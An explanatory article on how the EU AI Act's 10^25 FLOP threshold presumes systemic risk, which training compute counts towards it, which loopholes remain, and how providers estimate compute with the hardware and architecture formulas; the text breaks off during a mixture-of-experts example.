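# Tracking training compute and notifying the European Commission under the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

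## What the AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP and what it requires

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products that people and companies use. Chapter V covers the large, versatile models that many of those products run on, such as the language models behind chatbots. Every company that brings such a model to the EU market has duties under this chapter, and the developers of the most capable models have additional ones.

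The Act identifies the most capable models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. If that amount exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that the model is one of them and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, which contains these rules, and its AI Office handles supervision.

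### Terms the rule depends on

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers normally use for fractions and very large or small values. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. Under the Act, FLOP measures the total computation over the whole of training, whereas chip makers use FLOP per second to measure speed.

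Article 3 also defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and not yet on the market. It includes no measurable threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

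The 10^23 figure comes from Recital 98, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Under the recital, models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns) and a large amount of training data count as general, and training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation but changed it because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it judged unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The test includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

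The 10^23 FLOP criterion is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the criterion but isn't a general-purpose model, because its abilities are too narrow. A chess model trained with the same compute is also excluded, both because it is too narrow and because it doesn't produce the required type of output. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model if it turns out to be broadly capable. The 10^25 threshold is a hundred times higher and has a firmer legal basis, since legislators wrote it into the Act itself.

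Duties under Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering it for download counts, and so does offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

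How the Act applies to models that companies use internally is less clear. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Models used only for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the strongest models they keep in-house are out of scope. However, the exception and its limit come from recital 97, and a recital helps to interpret the law but does not create duties, so a court may eventually have to settle the question.

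The threshold depends on two more definitions. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's examples, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

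The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the time, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission accepts this in its guidelines. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, however, stays the same until it is amended.

### How Articles 51 and 52 work

The European Commission's *Article 51* text gives two ways for a model to become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are meant to assess with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of expert advisers. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model, and it can designate models below the threshold.

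Under the capability route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Separate rules determine which computation counts toward that total. Exceeding the threshold is treated as proof of high-impact capabilities until someone shows otherwise, and the Commission considers that the provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption.

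A model counts as a model with systemic risk from the moment it meets the capability condition, and the extra duties then apply without any decision by the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. Notification can therefore come well before classification, because a company that has planned a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the model exists that it will exceed the threshold.

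A provider may attach arguments to its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but doing so does not suspend its duties. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of the model, and may also fine the provider. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

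Read literally, Article 52(1) requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however its developer achieved them, but the European Commission states in its guidelines that only compute-based requirements trigger notification for now. That would change if the Commission adopted other benchmarks or thresholds through a delegated act, which lets it adjust technical parts of a law without reopening the whole text. Suppose an unusually efficient developer matched the leading models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model would seem to satisfy the first condition in Article 51, but on the Commission's reading the developer would not have to notify it. The Commission would have to find the model by other means and designate it.

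According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model classified as having systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

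These duties come on top of the ones that all providers of general-purpose models have: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these general duties, but not if the model has systemic risk, so an open-source developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP loses the exemption as well as taking on new obligations. The Commission expects providers to keep assessing and mitigating risks for as long as the model is in development or use.

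### Why the Act uses compute

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test, or at least a forecast of how it will perform. According to Recital 112, training takes considerable planning and upfront allocation of computing resources, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Regulators can thus learn of a powerful model while there is still time to prepare for it.

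Training compute also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. In defending its 10^23 criterion, the European Commission points out that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A compute threshold can therefore catch a small model trained on a vast amount of data, which a limit on size alone would miss, as well as a large model trained on little data, which a limit on data alone would miss. The Commission also considers compute reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate.

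Training compute also costs money, since every operation uses chip time and electricity. A high threshold therefore applies mostly to developers with large budgets, who can better afford to comply. The link between compute and budget is only rough, though. As chips get cheaper and more efficient, a fixed number of operations costs less each year and comes within reach of smaller companies.

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in ability if one developer had better data or training methods, so compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Recital 111, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It is disputed whether 10^25 FLOP still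 meets that standard, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

### The legal weight of the guidelines

The Act does not explain how to estimate compute, or at what stage of planning a developer "knows" that a model will exceed the threshold. Most of the practical answers come from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Before finalising them, the Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, took advice from a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, and presented a draft to the member states.

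The guidelines do not bind providers, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and that each case still needs its own assessment. A provider is therefore free to count its compute differently, but it would be departing from the stated view of the only body that enforces Chapter V, and might have to defend its method in court. Most providers will presumably follow the guidelines for that reason alone.

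### When the duties apply, and what the 2026 amendment left alone

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including notification, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office offered informal collaboration, especially to companies that had signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out detailed measures for meeting the Act's requirements. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information later in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

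Under the timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, as one model. This suggests that a version released in 2026 could still have until 2027 if the first model from its pre-training run was on the market before 2 August 2025.

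The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its best-known effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 and 52. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. Articles 113(b) and 111(3), which set the start date for general-purpose models and the extra time for older ones, are also unchanged.

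The amendment restates the Commission's power to change the threshold. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to adjust the figure by delegated act, without a new law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either institution can also revoke the power, or block a particular change within three months of receiving it.

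## Which computation counts towards the threshold

Article 51(2) sets a threshold for the cumulative computation used to train a model but does not list what counts towards it. Recital 111 partly fills this gap by including computation used across all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks or behaviour) and synthetic data generation (using an AI model to produce training data).

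In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count any computation that has helped to give the model its capabilities or is going to, especially the computation that goes directly into parameter updates. The Commission considered a complete list unworkable because training methods vary so much and change so fast. Instead, it gives examples of what to include and what to leave out, and warns that the exclusions may change.

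This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have two "training compute" figures, and the smaller one can be below 10^25 FLOP even when the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

The words "prior to deployment" leave some doubt about whether training after release counts. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission treats the updated version as the same model and expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, so the model would apparently cross the threshold under the Commission's reading. That reading fits the recital if each update counts as a separate deployment, but the guidelines do not explain this.

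### What providers must include

Most training repeats one cycle. In a forward pass, the model processes an example and produces an output. In a backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and then adjusts the parameters slightly. All of this computation counts towards the threshold, whether it happens in the large pre-training run, in fine-tuning on sample answers or in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

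Fine-tuning used to add little to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. It also estimates that about 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, was used after pre-training. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so these shares may not reflect current practice.

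Synthetic data can add much more compute. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

Discarded samples can account for most of the total compute. Generating text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, if the same model does both. If generating one sample takes 2 units and training on it takes 6, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 of them uses 200 units for generation and 60 for training, or 260 in total. If it could leave out the 90 rejected samples, it would report only 80.

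The rule counts the compute used to run the model that generates the data, but not the compute used to train that model. It also seems to apply to private data that a provider buys, since the test is whether the data is public, not who made it. The buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft of the rules, allowed reasonable estimates in this case if the provider documented its method. The final guidelines have no special provision for bought data, only a general tolerance for estimation error.

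Providers must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights that they build into a new model. This applies when they merge several trained models, for instance by averaging their weights, or use an old model's weights as the starting point for a new one. If a company merges two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even if the model is only slightly better than either original.

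If both models came from the same base model, adding their training compute together would count the base model's compute twice. The guidelines don't address this case. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and then adding the compute unique to each model. That is probably the right reading of the guidelines too, since the developer performed the shared computation only once.

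### What providers may leave out

**Public synthetic data.** Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. However, the European Commission does not define "publicly accessible" or specify when the data must have been published, or by whom. A provider could apparently generate a dataset, post it online, train on it and leave out the compute used to generate it, even though it would have to count that compute if it kept the dataset private.

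Compute used for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other evaluations doesn't count towards the threshold if the process is purely diagnostic and does not improve the model's capabilities. If the developer later trains the model on the transcripts, the evaluation compute probably does count, because the transcripts have become private synthetic data.

**Research.** Compute is exempt if it improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it. Examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. The AI Office's draft used timing instead, and excluded research, prototypes and small test runs before the large pre-training run. Under the final version, what matters is how the compute helped, so an experiment in the middle of training can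 be exempt, but an early run counts if its weights or private data end up in the model.

It can be hard to distinguish a failed experiment from rejected samples. The 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example count because they were part of a search that succeeded. If a developer generates a million samples, finds its instructions to the model were faulty, and starts again, the first million look like a failed experiment. But if the developer keeps 500 of them, the whole batch would seem to count.

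**Parent models in distillation.** In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "parent" or "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student may train on text generated by the teacher or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. The compute used to train the teacher is exempt. The compute used to generate the student's training data with the teacher is not listed as exempt, and if that data is private, the rule on synthetic data appears to cover it.

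**Auxiliary models.** Developers often train extra models to guide the main one, and the compute used to train these extra models does not count towards the threshold. Examples include reward models, which score outputs, often by predicting how people would rate them, and value functions, which estimate how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out.

**Recomputed activations.** A forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Developers need not count this repeated work, which adds nothing to the model's abilities, even though it uses chip time.

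### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

Developers train reasoning models partly by having them make several attempts at each of many problems, such as mathematics or programming problems. A program or a reward model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful approaches more likely. The guidelines contain no specific rule for this process, so a provider has to apply the general rules to each step.

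The parameter updates clearly count, and so does generating the attempts, because the attempts are private synthetic data made by forward passes. Attempts that score badly also count. Even when every attempt at a problem fails and the model learns nothing from them, the compute should count, by analogy with the 90 rejected samples. Training the reward model does not count.

It is less clear whether the compute used to run the reward model counts. The exemption covers only the compute used to train auxiliary models. The reward model's scores contribute to the main model's capabilities, so under the general rule a cautious provider would count the compute used to produce them, which can be a lot when a large reward model scores millions of attempts. The same reasoning applies to the environment in which a model practises. Running a short program that the model wrote takes few floating-point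 operations, but a detailed physical simulation could take many.

It is also unclear what to count when the value function shares parameters with the main model. The European Commission exempts the training of an auxiliary model "whether or not" it coincides with the model in question, but counts all compute that directly updates that model's parameters. In a shared network, the same backward pass trains the value function and updates the main model's parameters. The provider should probably count that pass, since the Commission singles out parameter updates as compute to include.

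### How the Joint Research Centre study drew the line

The study by Erben and colleagues came out of the expert pool that advised the Commission, but it represents only its authors' views. They recommend including computation by default, because rules written for particular techniques would soon be out of date. For any unclear technique, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
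2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is meant to separate material useful only for training one particular model from material any developer could reuse. The paper treats reusable material as an ordinary dataset, and nobody counts the computation used to produce such datasets.

The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 purely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP, some 540 times less, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The moves reflected the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The answer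 to the second question is therefore yes, and the search counts.

A language model that learns from its own attempts goes through a cycle similar to AlphaGo Zero's, although AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model. The Commission's rules would also count the computation used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games, because the games would be non-public synthetic data.

The two approaches differ on several other points:

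| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data that other models could reuse | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Running a teacher to write reusable text for a student | Appears to count if the text is private | Does not count |
| Training an auxiliary model that learns together with the main model | Does not count | Counts |
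| Building a larger model out of several trained ones | Compute behind all the reused weights counts | Only the largest contribution counts |
| Minor operations below 20% of the total | No exemption | No detailed tracking needed |

Erben and colleagues argue that the compute used to generate a synthetic data sample varies too much to measure consistently. One developer might generate 10 answers to get a good one, while another might generate 100. Developers can also store the data and reuse it for many models, and an auditor would struggle to identify which model generated it. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

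These practical problems are serious, but the paper concedes that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance capabilities. The Commission could hardly exempt an activity that legislators had named. The recital makes no exception for public synthetic data, so the same wording could be used to challenge the Commission's exemption for it.

The study's own distinction between compute that counts and compute that doesn't is also a fine one in places. One of its examples is Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI refined using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study excludes the compute used to write the answers, even those from the model itself, because other developers could reuse them. It includes the compute used to calculate how probable the model found each answer, because those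 figures are useful only for that model. The distinction made little difference in this case, since calculating the probabilities and training the model with them took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP together, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. It could matter a great deal for a model trained mainly on its own attempts.

In distillation, neither Erben and colleagues nor the Commission would count the training of a finished teacher model. Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to run the teacher when the student learns from its probabilities. They would also count the training of both models when two models learn from each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The Commission exempts auxiliary models without distinguishing this case.

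The two rules could give very different totals for combined models. A developer might combine ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into a "mixture-of-experts" model, which activates only some of its parts for each piece of text. The Commission's rule on reused weights would give a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the study's rule would give 2 × 10^24 plus any later training. The study justifies the lower figure on the ground that combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. It accepts that a developer could hide compute this way and says that regulators should reconsider if that happens.

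The study's 20% rule is meant to spare providers from tracking every small operation. A provider could certify that everything it left out came to less than 20% of total compute, although the regulator could still ask for a particular technique to be counted. The study's reason for choosing 20% is that there is little point in tracking items smaller than the error in measuring compute. The two usual ways of estimating compute gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and a combined estimate would still be off by nearly 20%.

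This rule works for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP but not for one close to the threshold. A provider that has tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and omitted just under 20% of the total could be at 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold. Post-training of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1 would also fall right at the limit. The Commission did not adopt the rule. Although the Commission allows for error in the overall estimate, a provider still has to include the small items, if only roughly.

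### Loopholes, and how far the guidelines close them

Any rule that counts only some computation gives developers a reason to shift work to computation that isn't counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined several techniques that could give a model advanced capabilities while keeping its official compute below a legal threshold. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, which address only some of their concerns.

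**Fine-tuning.** If fine-tuning didn't count, a developer could avoid the threshold by training a model to just below it and using the remaining compute for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that fine-tuning probably counted under the AI Act, but found it unclear whether all of it did. For the United States, they proposed counting it only above 15% of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a published scaling law, a formula relating compute to performance. They calculated that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. The Commission counts all fine-tuning by the provider, so a developer can't use it to stay below the threshold.

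**Model expansion.** A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then training the result. The Commission's rule on reused weights applies here too, so the compute used to produce the original weights counts towards the total. If only the new training counted, each stage could stay below 10^25 FLOP even when their sum exceeded it.

Expansion can also reduce total training compute, by 20% to 76% in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. They suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^24. The guidelines don't include a lower threshold for these models, which seems reasonable because the savings are hard to distinguish from those of any other improvement in training methods. A separate threshold for each technique would need constant revision.

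**Distillation and other reuse.** The most serious gap concerns teacher models. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss distillation together with two related methods from reinforcement learning: kickstarting, in which a trained model guides a new one that may surpass it, and reincarnation, which uses earlier models to speed up a new model's training. They estimate that such methods can achieve similar capabilities with as little as about a tenth of the compute.

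The evidence for a tenfold saving is uneven. One experiment found that the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Kickstarting cut the number of training steps nearly tenfold, but in reinforcement-learning agents, not large language models. Some of the other examples show only that the student was much smaller than its teacher, not that it was equally capable. The paper acknowledges that most of these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

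Even a smaller saving could matter near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 500-billion-parameter teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of private training data, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student on this and other data with a further 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the student's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. This total includes the compute used to run the teacher but not the much larger amount used to train it.

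Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The EU could regulate every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for reused models by the amount of compute saved, to about 10^24 FLOP. Either would cover the student in this example. But the first would also cover very small students far weaker than their teachers, and the second depends on the tenfold estimate. The Commission adopted neither, and it expressly exempts the training of parent models, which leaves this gap open.

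The exemption covers only what a student learns from a teacher's outputs. If the developer copies the teacher's weights into the new model, the teacher's training compute counts. In kickstarting and reincarnation, the teacher's compute could therefore either count or be exempt, depending on what the developer reuses.

A provider's own distilled models arguably inherit the status of the original. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, the original model's compute carries over to versions made by distillation or quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for parent models. However, the European Commission mentions distillation and quantisation when it explains why everything from one large pre-training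 run counts as the same model. A small version of a company's flagship model might therefore count as part of the flagship, regardless of the compute used to make it. A distilled model with a large pre-training run of its own looks more like a new model, but the guidelines do not define the boundary between the two cases.

**Unreleased teachers.** Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student for sale. The Act may still cover the teacher, because the European Commission regards some internal use as placing on the market. Producing training data for a commercial model could arguably qualify, although the developer might reply that the teacher was only a research tool. If the teacher is covered, the developer has to notify the Commission about it, but the student can still be below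 the threshold.

A developer could use the exemption for reward models in a similar way, by training a very large reward model and using its scores to improve a smaller main model. None of the compute used to train the reward model would count towards the threshold, although it might contribute a good deal to the main model's performance.

Developers who rely on these exemptions take some legal risk, because the guidelines do not bind the courts. Training a teacher clearly contributes to the student's capabilities under the ordinary meaning of the Commission's general rule. If a developer built the teacher solely for that purpose, a court could find that training it was "intended to enhance" the student and count it under recital 111. The Commission could still designate the student as a model with systemic risk.

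## Two ways to estimate training compute

Once a provider knows which computation counts, it has to work out how many operations it involved. The result is always an estimate because, as Erben and colleagues point out, drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect how many operations the hardware actually performs.

The European Commission describes two methods in Annex A.2 of its guidelines. The hardware method estimates compute from the number of chips used, how long they ran and how fast. The architecture method uses the model's size and the amount of data it processed. Providers may choose whichever suits what they are estimating, so they can use one method for pre-training and the other for a later stage. They may also use a different method if it is accurate enough.

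### The hardware method

The formula for the hardware method is:

**C = N × L × H × U**

- *C* is the training compute in FLOP.
- *N* is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- *L* is how long they ran, in seconds.
- *H* is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the cluster has several types of chip, *H* is an average weighted by the number of each type.

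One of the Commission's examples is "Model H", an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on the H100, a GPU made by Nvidia. Chip-hours already combine *N* and *L*, so 370,000 hours is about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%:

1.33 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

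The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to get right. Chips never reach their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. An error in utilisation causes a proportional error in the total, so a provider that picked a number from this range could be wrong by a factor of three. It needs a figure from its own run, or from smaller test runs if training hasn't started. Breakdowns have much less effect. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

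The formula needs the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The "GPU utilisation" percentage in common monitoring tools measures how much of the time a chip is busy, and it can be close to 100% while the run achieves only 40% of peak speed. Using that percentage in the formula would then make the total about two and a half times too high.

**Number formats.** A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a provider that trains in 8-bit format has to use the higher peak speed for *H*.

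Changing the number format does not change the FLOP count for a given model and dataset, though training finishes sooner in a lower-precision format. At the same utilisation, a cluster performs twice as many FLOP in a month of 8-bit training as in a month of 16-bit training.

Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule, arguing that two models trained with equal FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in ability. When one chip handles work in two formats, they suggest using its peak speed for the smaller format, which may overstate the total. They find experimental models such as BitNet harder to handle. These models store each parameter in a single bit and replace most multiplications with much simpler steps. For them, they suggest cutting the multiplier in the architecture formula from 6 to as little as 0.16. However, they derive that figure from the energy each operation uses,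 which the Act does not measure. The figure would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that every operation counts the same.

The hardware method counts all the computation that ran on the chips, whatever the training technique. This makes it useful for unusual training methods, but it also includes work that the Commission exempts, such as training a reward model or recomputing activations. If a provider recomputes every forward pass to save memory, the chips perform about a third more operations than the provider has to count. Records of chip use can't separate two processes running at the same time on the same chip, so a provider that wants to exclude one of them may have to run it on separate hardware. The method is also of little use for work done on someone else's chips, for instance when a provider buys text generated by another company's model.

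### The architecture method

The general formula for the architecture method multiplies the number of full passes made during training (each a forward pass plus a backward pass) by the number of operations in one full pass. For some large, dense language models built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the European Commission accepts a shortcut:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

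*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass takes four operations, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter should change.

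The same reasoning gives the cost of other kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Generating text (forward pass only) | 2 |
| Training | 6 |
| Training that passes errors back through frozen parameters | 4 |
| Training that repeats every forward pass to save memory | 8, of which 2 are exempt |

Frozen parameters are ones the developer keeps fixed during training, for example when adding image recognition to a finished language model. The training software still uses them in the forward pass and to send errors back through the model, but it doesn't need to calculate changes to them.

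A token counts toward *D* each time the model trains on it. The Commission's "Model G" had a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer made 164 passes through the data, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model well above the threshold. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

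According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, these chips would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

The formula can also check the hardware estimate for Model H. With 1 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to reach 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The guidelines don't give Model H's token count, but probably either the true utilisation was far below the assumed 50% or the chip-hours included other work. The example shows how much a hardware estimate can depend on a guessed utilisation.

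**Long texts.** The shortcut leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. As a fraction of 6*PD*, the omitted compute is roughly *T* / (12 × *W*), where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *W* is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

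Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4% to the simple estimate for texts of about 8,000 tokens, which made up most of its training, and about 67% for texts of 131,000 tokens, which made up about 5%. The weighted average is about 7%. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 7% more than the simple formula. They conclude that 6*PD* is good enough for most training, but that a developer training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens needs a fuller formula. If a model of this width trained entirely on million-token texts with ordinary attention, its training compute would be about six times the simple estimate.

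The Commission's test for when attention is negligible appears to contain a mistake. A footnote in the guidelines allows developers to leave attention out of the estimate if the model has far more *parameters* than one-twelfth of the input length in tokens. Any modern model would pass, since a twelfth of a million tokens is only about 83,000. The paper that the footnote relies on, Kaplan et al. (2020), compares one-twelfth of the input length with the model's width instead. Llama 3.1 405B would pass the width test easily at 8,000 tokens, but only narrowly at 131,000.

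Some image models apply the same parameters many times to different parts of a picture, so their compute depends on image size as well as the number of parameters. The Commission used the hardware method for the one image generator on its list.

### The mixture-of-experts problem

The shortcut can give badly wrong estimates for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks ("experts"). Developers usually train the experts together from the start as parts of one model, so the rule on combining separately trained models doesn't apply. Such a model has two parameter counts: the total, and the much smaller number active for any one token.

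DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two counts give very different results:

- Active parameters: 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

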